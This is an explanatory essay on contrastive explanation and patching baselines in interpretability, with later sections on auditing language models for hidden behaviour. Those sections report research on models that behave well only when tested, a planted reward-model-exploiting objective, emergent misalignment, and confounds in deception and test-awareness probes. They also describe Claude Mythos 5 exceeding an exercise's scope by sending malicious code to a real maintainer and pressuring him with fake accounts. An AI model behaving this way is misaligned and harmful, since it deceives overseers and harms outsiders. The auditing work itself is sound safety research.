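A shared convention makes results comparable, but it favours methods that use it. Arad and colleagues report scores for one search method with three kinds of replacement. On a task where GPT-2 small has to name the right person, the score measures the gap from the full model's behaviour. The gap was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants, but the scoring also used counterfactual values. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, the score measures how well a search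 picks out the right edges. Counterfactual values came last there, with 0.73, compared with 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.78 for means. Those differences are small, and a different search with counterfactual values did best, at 0.81.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which introduces another search method, found that changing the baseline changes how methods rank. Several gradient-based methods did well when the researchers replaced activations with those from another prompt, but much worse when they replaced them with zeros. A high leaderboard rank is therefore evidence of how well a method works with the baseline that leaderboard uses.

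### Does everything become a cause?

An invariantist doesn't need to choose a baseline. Applied to a network, Montminy and Russo's account would count a component as a cause of the output if at least one relevant replacement makes a significant difference. They always treat removing the cause as relevant, and setting a component to zero is the closest equivalent, because it then adds nothing to the residual stream. On this account, A is therefore a cause of the 7, and a researcher who used only corrupted prompts has missed it.

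Optimal ablation judges a component by the replacement that does the least harm, whereas the invariantist judges it by any relevant replacement, including the most harmful one. For the median component in Li and Janson's comparison, zeroing did nine times as much harm as the optimal constant, so the two approaches could produce very different lists of causes.

If every replacement were relevant, the invariantist's list would include almost every component. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. With values that extreme, nearly any component connected to the output could change it. Montminy and Russo can exclude such values because an activation 15 times its usual size doesn't lie between the actual value and zero, isn't a small variation on the actual value, and isn't supported by any norm.

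Even so, zeroing almost any component will change the logits slightly, so "significantly" has to exclude trivial changes, just as it excludes the pull of a distant planet on a rock. McDonnell faces the same problem, because removing any earlier event whose influence could have reached the bottle would change the breaking in some minute way. He therefore counts only changes to features of the effect that matter in the context, such as whether the bottle broke. For a language model, that could mean whether the top token changed, or whether a logit difference fell by more than some amount. The invariantist therefore still needs something very like a contrast for the effect, even without one for the cause.

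With a sensible threshold, not everything is a cause, but general-purpose components, such as the first MLP layer of GPT-2, will be causes of nearly every output. An invariantist can accept this, just as they accept that oxygen is a cause of every fire. But researchers usually also want to know how much a component matters and to which behaviour, and the invariantist can't answer either question without saying what replaced the component's activation.

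## Answering a person's why-question about a model

Suppose a bank uses a simple model to decide on loans. The model takes an applicant's income in thousands of pounds, adds two points for each year in their current job, subtracts their debts in thousands, and approves the loan if the score is at least 40. It rejects Maria's application and approves her neighbour Tom's.

| | Maria | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
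| Income | 40 | 40 |
| Debts | 10 | 12 |
| Years in job | 2 | 7 |
| Score | 34 | 42 |

If Maria asks why the model refused the loan rather than granting it, her debts, her income and her time in the job are each a good answer. She would have got the loan if she had owed 4 instead of 10, earned 46, or been in the job for five years.

If a loan applicant asks why the model refused her but approved Tom, neither her income nor her debts explain it, because Tom earns the same and owes more. She would have scored 32 with Tom's debts and 44 with his seven years in the job, so the difference in their time in the job explains why he got the loan and she did not.

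A question that compares her with Tom fixes both the cause-side and the effect-side contrast, much as a second prompt does in activation patching. If someone asks only "why refused rather than granted?", the effect-side contrast is fixed, but whoever answers has to choose the cause-side one. The bank could then truthfully mention only her debts, only her income, or only her job.

### What people want when they ask why

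In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to one another. (A different Miller rescored the GPT-2 circuit.) Tim Miller thought people building explainable AI relied too much on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

He concludes that people ask contrastive questions, usually because something surprised them, and that the foil is what they had expected. They also want one or two causes, not the complete set. Causes satisfy them more than probabilities do, so telling Maria that the bank refuses most people like her would be a poor answer. Explaining is also social, in that the explainer chooses what to say based on what they think the other person already believes, and the other person can ask a follow-up question.

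People often leave the foil of a why-question unstated. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. The answer "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

A designer might try to avoid the problem by reading every "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" Miller reports Lipton's objection that a full answer would then have to include all the causes of P. Like Gijsbers, the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. They think people who ask a plain why-question typically just want to know how something came about.

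Miller's survey is better evidence about what people ask than about what they should be told. He suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better if the explainer's aim is to build trust. A bank might prefer to give that kind of explanation, but Maria wants to know what actually made the difference.

### Miller's definitions

Miller's later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), formally defines the two kinds of question. He calls "Why P rather than Q?" an alternative question, where Q is a foil that did not happen. He calls "Why P here but Q there?" a congruent question, where Q is a surrogate, an outcome that happened in another case. Ylikoski (2001) had argued in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation* that a fact and its foil must exclude each other. Maria's refusal and Tom's approval don't exclude each other, so Miller needs the second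 category. Congruent questions can also compare one applicant at two times or under two versions of the model.

The definitions build on the causal models of Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which equations determine each variable's value from others. A cause of an outcome is, roughly, a smallest set of actual values that one could change so that the outcome would not have occurred. For a congruent question about two runs of the same model, the pair "X = x in the first case, X = y in the second" is a contrastive cause if:

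1. X = x is at least part of a cause of the first outcome.
2. X = y is at least part of a cause of the second outcome.
3. The two sides have no values in common.
4. No larger set of variables meets the first three conditions.

An alternative question involves only one case, so Miller requires that the foil did not happen and that X = y would be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation the model allows.

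His main example is a program that classifies pictures of small creatures. It labels one a bee rather than a fly because the creature has a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly has no stinger and two wings. Bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, so the explanation omits these features. The answer is the same if someone asks why the program labeled one picture a bee and another a fly, because only one combination of features counts as a fly. Maria's two questions have different answers because there are many ways to qualify for a loan.

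The congruent definition gives an odd result for Maria and Tom. Maria's debts of 10 are a cause of her refusal, since lower debts would have got her the loan. Tom's debts of 12 are a cause of his approval, since debts of 15 would have lost him the loan. Because the two values differ, "10 rather than 12" counts as a contrastive cause, even though owing as much as Tom would have lowered Maria's score. Miller proves that swapping in all the differences together produces the other outcome, but he doesn't require each swap to help. Testing one swap at a time, as in patching, would exclude the debts, but it would also miss differences that only matter together, such as the bee's stinger and wings.

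A contrastive explanation also depends on what the person knows. In Miller's definition for alternative questions, the person must accept that the fact happened and the foil did not, and the explanation must tell them something they were unsure of. It must also be as small as possible, whereas a contrastive cause is as large as possible. If the program labels a spider "unknown" because it finds only seven legs, the explanation is that it found seven rather than the eight it needed for the label "spider".

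Miller also proves that, in his framework, explaining P rather than Q picks out the same values as explaining P on the assumption that exactly one of P and Q happens. This is close to Hitchcock's proposal, which led to the logit difference when the outcomes were "are" and "is".

### Keeping only what separates two answers

Miller's definitions assume that the explainer already knows the causal model. For a neural network, someone has to find the relevant causes first. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues developed a method for text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021).

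Such a model turns a text into a vector h, and its last layer multiplies h by one set of weights for each label. If w₁ is the weights for the label the model chose and w₂ the weights for the foil, their logits are w₁ · h and w₂ · h. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract the foil's weights from the chosen label's to get a direction, u = w₁ − w₂. The logit difference is then u · h.
2. Keep only the part of h that lies along u, which is (u · h / u · u) u. Everything else in h raises or lowers both logits equally.
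3. Remove something from the input or from h, such as a word or a concept, and see how the choice between the two labels changes.

Suppose h is (3, 5), the weights for "refuse" are (2, 1), and the weights for "grant" are (1, 1). The logits are 11 and 8, and u is (1, 0). Step 2 turns h into (3, 0), which gives logits of 6 and 3, so the difference is still 3. The second number in h might represent that the application is complete, which favours both decisions equally over asking for more documents.

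Jacovi and colleagues measure the change in step 3 by dividing the probability of the chosen label by the combined probability of that label and the foil, before and after the removal. This ratio depends only on the difference between the two labels' logits, which the projection in step 2 does not change. The projection therefore does not affect the score, although it does show which part of the vector separates the two labels.

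They applied the method to a model that guesses which of 27 professions a person has from a short biography. When they hid names and pronouns, the ratio for paralegal against attorney fell by 10.5 percentage points on average. The ratio fell by 1.2 points against accountant and by only 0.02 against composer. The model was using names and pronouns to tell paralegals from attorneys, two similar jobs with very different proportions of women in the data. Someone who asked only why the model chose paralegal rather than composer would have found that hiding these words had almost no effect.

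The size of the effect depended heavily on how the researchers removed the information about gender. When they erased from h every direction that a linear classifier could use to predict a person's recorded gender, instead of hiding words, the ratio for paralegal against attorney changed by 80 points. Hiding names and pronouns may leave other clues to gender in the text. Erasing the directions may also remove information about the job, since only 9 per cent of the paralegals were men. Both methods used the same foil, so stating the foil wasn't enough to determine the answer.

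### Do contrasts help people?

Yin and Neubig found only a small benefit when students used contrastive explanations to predict a model's choices. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether such explanations help people learn a task.

Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals, fitness and preferences. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with help from a simulated AI that was right 71.4 per cent of the time, then another five alone. The researchers recruited 800 people online and kept 628 after excluding those who answered carelessly or did little better than chance with the AI's help.

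One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's suggestion with all the reasons for it. Three more groups saw only the reasons that distinguished the suggestion from a foil. In the first of these, the foil was a random exercise. In the second, it was the choice the participant had made before seeing the AI's. In the third, it was a likely wrong answer that a second model predicted from other people's choices, and the screen presented it as what many people would choose.

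| Help during the 14 questions | Score on the last five | Effect size compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 32% | – |
| All the reasons, no foil | 39% | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Random foil | 41% | 0.40 |
| Participant's own choice as foil | 43% | 0.47 |
| Predicted foil | 47% | 0.65 |

After adjusting for how people did on the first five questions, scores were 0.35 standard deviations higher with the predicted foil than with the explanation without a foil (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). This is a modest gain of about 0.4 more correct answers out of five.

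The evidence that people need the right foil is weaker. The predicted foil did better than the random one by 0.26, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suited the fictional person in some way. More surprisingly, using the participant's own choice as the foil did not significantly improve on giving no foil. One possible reason is that participants in this group saw an ordinary explanation when they had already agreed with the AI, so they had fewer contrasts to learn from.

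Contrastive explanations didn't improve people's decisions while they had the AI's help. Accuracy was 56 per cent with the predicted foil and 58 per cent without one. When the AI was wrong, 58 per cent of answers followed it in both groups. In those cases the foil was also wrong, and usually a worse choice, so the comparison made the AI's mistake look good. Buçinca and colleagues mention a fact-checking study in which people relied less on wrong predictions after seeing evidence for and against a claim. Giving evidence for both sides may therefore work better than explaining why the AI's choice is better than another.

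The experiment measured what people learned about exercise over a single session. It didn't test whether they understood the AI, so it provides little evidence about whether Maria would come to understand the bank's model.

### Whose foil?

The main criticism of these methods is that the designer may choose a different foil from the one the person has in mind. Many methods use the model's second most likely answer, or the nearest case with a different answer. Buçinca and colleagues object that these foils reflect how the model represents the problem, not how a person understands it. Maria may have expected a smaller loan or a higher interest rate, and if the bank only ever explains why it refused her loan rather than granting it, it never has to compare her with Tom.

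Jacovi and colleagues reply that people will assume some foil anyway, so it is better to state one. If the stated foil isn't the one Maria had in mind, she can see that the bank has answered a different question and ask again.

The bank could also ask Maria. This has a drawback, as participants who had to choose first felt less competent and less in control than those who saw a predicted foil. But they were hearing criticism of their own decisions, whereas Maria would only be saying what she wanted to know. Miller suggests that where asking isn't possible, a system could infer the foil from what is unusual about the case, or even from gestures and eye movements. Predictions based on other people's behaviour worked reasonably well for exercises, but participants' choices varied a lot, so a single average prediction will often be wrong about a particular person.

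### Models that predict their own patching results

A language model can answer follow-up questions itself, but its account of its own reasoning may be wrong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve such accounts by training models on the results of experiments, including activation patching.

They used pairs of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", each followed by the same list of possible answers. They took activations at one token from the second prompt, averaged them over a block of eight or nine layers, and put the average into each of those layers while the model ran on the first prompt. Then they gave a copy of the model the first prompt, the averaged activation, the token and the layers, and asked whether the answer would change and what answer the patched model would give.

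| Model answering questions about Qwen3-8B | Both parts right |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without seeing the activation | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, since Qwen predicted its own results better than Llama did. Llama also predicted its own results better than Qwen did (48.6 versus 41.7 per cent). But Qwen's score fell only about four points without the activation, so most of its success came from the prompt and the location of the patch.

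The location of a patch can be very informative about whether it will change the answer. Li and colleagues balanced the data only roughly to prevent a model from doing well by guessing from location alone. In the Llama test set, patching the subject's last token in the first eight layers changed the answer in 449 of 478 cases.

Even a correct prediction holds only for the chosen pair of prompts. For "Paris is a city in", an activation from a prompt about Rome might change the answer to "Italy", while one from a prompt about Marseille would probably leave it at "France". The model making the prediction isn't given the second prompt, so a reader can't tell what the comparison was unless someone adds where the activation came from. The training pairs also always changed the subject and kept the relation, so the results don't show how well a model would predict the effects of other kinds of patches.

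Another of their experiments used a question closer to what an ordinary user might ask. They gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B" and asked whether its answer would change without the hint. The contrast is explicit because the baseline is the same question without the hint. The trained model was completely right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama predicting Qwen's answers. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although removing the hint changed its answer in about two thirds.

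Li and colleagues warn that people may trust such reports too much, and recommend checking them against direct experiments when the stakes are high. The bank can easily do this in Maria's case by rerunning its model on her application with her time in the job changed to Tom's seven years.

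## Auditing a model for hidden behaviour: what a contrast can miss

Someone auditing a model for hidden behaviour has to choose a comparison without knowing what they are looking for, whereas Maria's bank knows which applicant to compare her with. Patching between two prompts can't detect a component that has the same activation on both, like A in the sum of five and two. Researchers studying a narrow task often want to exclude such background components, but a hidden mechanism may be one of them.

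### A model that behaves well in tests

Suppose a model refuses a request when a score is above zero. A harm component adds 3 if the request is harmful, a test component adds 2 if the prompt looks like a test, and the network always subtracts 4. In a test, the model refuses a harmful request (score 1) and complies with a harmless one (−2). In ordinary use, it complies with even the harmful request (−1).

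An auditor starts from the harmful request in a test and replaces one component at a time. The table assumes that 5 per cent of ordinary prompts look like tests and 10 per cent are harmful. It also assumes that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) created the test component and did not change the harm component.

| Source of the replacement | Score after replacing the test component | Score after replacing the harm component |
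| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless request in a test | 1 | −2 |
| Same harmful request in ordinary use | −1 | 1 |
| Mean over ordinary use | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Same prompt, model before fine-tuning | −1 | 1 |

An auditor who uses only the first pair will conclude that the model refuses because the request is harmful. This correctly explains why the model refuses this request rather than the harmless one, but it wrongly suggests that the model would also refuse it in ordinary use. A more complicated model might have a component that responds only when a request is harmful and appears in a test. Patching with the same pair would find that component, because the two requests differ in harmfulness, but the auditor would probably label it a harm detector.

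The other three contrasts all expose the test component, but they also produce false alarms. A realistic prompt usually differs from a test in layout, length and tone, so patching also picks out components that track those features. Using a mean over ordinary use picks out components that respond to whatever is unusual about the prompt, including its topic, and may give a component a value that no prompt produces. The model before fine-tuning also differs in everything else that fine-tuning changed, such as writing style.

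A contrast with the earlier model can also miss the responsible components. If the earlier model already behaved differently in tests, those components may be the same in both models. Fine-tuning could also leave the component that detects tests unchanged and alter only how later layers use its output. Patching that component would then have no effect, and the auditor would have to patch the later layers.

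### A planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in a model and gave the model to auditors. To plant the objective, they first trained the model on documents about errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

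Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. The successful methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit the objective, and searches of the training data.

None of these methods needs a matched pair of prompts. An active sparse autoencoder feature stands out because its value is usually zero. Odd behaviour stands out against what people expect of a chatbot, and a strange document against the rest of the training data. Two requests for recipes would probably both have triggered the objective, so patching between them might have shown how the model chose its ingredients, but not why it kept adding chocolate.

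The result is encouraging, but Marks and colleagues planted the objective using documents that described the errors. If an objective arose by accident, there might be no such documents to find.

### The model before fine-tuning as the baseline

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area can make it give harmful answers in unrelated ones. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They used the original model as the baseline to find which attention heads were responsible.

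For each fine-tuned model, they found a direction associated with misalignment by averaging the difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then copied one head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far the original model's activations turned towards that direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked in the top five for all three fine-tuned models.

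Next they did the reverse. As each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows how often another model judged the answers coherent but misaligned, with 16 answers to each of nine prompts.

| Subject of the bad advice | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
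| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter for finance and sports. For medicine, random heads produced about a third of the reduction. Many misaligned answers also remained, and Haseeb and Tahir don't claim to have found a complete circuit.

Shared locations alone are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads overlap even between unrelated tasks. Haseeb and Tahir therefore moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another and measured how strongly the receiving model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. On a scale where 0 is the effect of the original model's outputs and 1 is the effect of the receiving model's own, the transfers' average scores ranged from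 0.59 to 1.19. So the heads were partly interchangeable, at least for this preference on nine pairs of answers.

As a control, they fine-tuned a fourth copy on good medical advice and restored the original outputs of the five heads they had selected for the harmful medical model. The fourth model's preference barely changed, from −0.151 to −0.147. So restoring these heads doesn't make every fine-tuned model favour aligned answers more. But any kind of fine-tuning might still tend to change these heads. Running the head search on the fourth model, or using that model as a donor in the transfers, would test this.

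Even with these controls, comparing against the original model can't reveal a mechanism that model already had. If fine-tuning only made existing harmful tendencies easier to trigger, this method could find the trigger but miss the components that produce the harmful content.

### What a detector learns from its training pairs

Auditors also train probes to detect deception or test awareness from a model's activations. In a common design for deception, the model reads the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The researchers leave out the last few tokens so that the text stops before it states the fact. Because the statement is the same both times, the probe can learn only from what the instruction changes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 306 such facts and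 takes the difference to represent an intent to deceive.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 per cent and the choice of layer 2.7 per cent. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the wording explained 71.0 per cent.

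Performance is the chance that a probe ranks a deceptive answer above an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing. The usual pair of instructions averaged 0.69 over ten datasets. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised this to 0.80, but those pairs were chosen after the results were known. In a fairer test on artificial data, where the type of deception was known beforehand, the pair matching that type beat the usual one for 12 of 16 types.

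Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent. Their control pairs partly support this, since probes trained on seven other behaviours, such as joking and role-play, formed a separate group. But telling a model to deceive also changes what it must do to obey. The usual probe flagged innocent fiction and, in one example, a Boeing spokesperson's truthful answer to a question the company wanted to avoid.

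Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested obedience directly. They asked models questions such as whether the Moon landing was staged, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a conspiracy theorist. They also put both answers after the same character's instructions, so that a probe couldn't use the instructions to tell the answers apart. In another test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. The table gives the chance that a probe ranked a true answer above a false one in Llama 3.3 70B.

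| What differs within the training pairs | Answers after different instructions | Answers after the same instructions | True answer breaks a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| True or false statement | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True or false reply in the same conversation | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True or false statement, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

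The probe in the first row did well only when the instructions revealed the answer. Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row by adding examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, so that giving the true answer meant disobeying. Its score after shared instructions is better evidence than its perfect score on the formatting test, which, as they say, is unsurprising because they had trained it to ignore obedience.

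Obedience can't explain every failure, though. The probe in the third row did worst on the formatting test but stayed accurate when the instructions were the same, even though the true answer went against those instructions too. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that other confounders remain.

A probe's performance also depends on whether the deception in its training data was instructed or spontaneous. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that probes trained on spontaneous deception were almost perfect on instructed deception. In the other direction, from instructed to spontaneous, probes for particular types of deception did no better than chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly found that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions don't consistently rank a model's actual lies.

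Detectors of test awareness can respond to a prompt's layout rather than its purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. When she rewrote user requests in a benchmark layout, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5 per cent of them as tests. It labelled none of her conversational test prompts as tests. Training a probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout reduced the error rate on the rewritten requests to 7.2 per cent.

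The second probe may still have learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from rather than its purpose, because all the user requests came from one collection and the conversational test prompts from another. Devbunova acknowledges that some of her data only approximates the intended categories.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic but differ in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. Matching the prompts keeps a probe built from them from picking up differences in layout, but the probe may respond to explicit mentions of a test and miss subtler signs. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), a language model rewrites each test prompt seven times, and a probe selects the version that seems most like ordinary use. If that probe mainly tracks layout, the selected version may look informal but still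 be recognisable as a test.

### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Developers also use such pairs to change how a model behaves, by finding a direction that separates test prompts from realistic ones and suppressing it while the model runs. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, using sparse autoencoder features and pairs that described a scenario as either fictional or real. A direction from such a pair may represent fiction in general as well as tests.

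Anthropic (2026) also assessed evaluation awareness in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and had little effect elsewhere. Anthropic offers two readings. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, even in ordinary use. Suppressing an unrelated direction by the same amount would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but wouldn't decide between these readings.

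*Evaluation Awareness*, by Hugo Bowne-Anderson, reports a similar rise in cooperation with misuse for Claude Mythos Preview. Even under suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. This comparison favours the older models, because they could still behave better whenever they suspected a test. It shows that the newer model did better on these tests, but it doesn't show what the suppression removed.

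### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The model also had internet access. It submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that these actions caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

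Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have attacked them because it thought they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with different prompts and no internet access. During a long task, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before it submitted the code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet.

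They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, and ran the model 25 times with each. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The attack rate didn't fall, and with all 16 clarifications the model continued in every run. But its answers to direct questions changed, and after about four clarifications it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

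The null result shows that adding this information to the summary wasn't enough to stop the attack. The summary did affect the model's behaviour, though. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

A small effect is harder to rule out, because the attack rate could not rise any further and 25 attacks in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 86 per cent. The clarifications might also have weakened the model's tendency to attack, but not enough to stop it attacking.

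The result also doesn't show that Mythos 5 attacked while believing that the maintainer was real. The researchers varied what they told the model, which may not have changed what it relied on while acting. With all 16 clarifications in place, they also asked it about the maintainer after each turn. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although most of its new observations suggested that the maintainer was real. An answer given before the attack is therefore a poor guide to what the model would say during it.

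Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was using motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it continue. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation in 90 per cent of its answers, though many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit a general bias towards seeing simulations. A task that the model could continue only if the maintainer was real would help to distinguish these explanations.

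Comparing models raises the same difficulty as comparing prompts. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment test, and newer Claude models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

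An auditor would learn little about the attack by patching between a run with no clarifications and a run with 16, because the model attacks in both. Adding the order not to attack gives a better contrast, since the model then usually stops. Patching between the prompts with and without the order could locate the components that respond to it. But both prompts still describe the job as a hacking competition, so the comparison couldn't show whether the model attacks because of that description. To test that, the auditor would need a run in which the model deals with the same maintainer during ordinary programming work.
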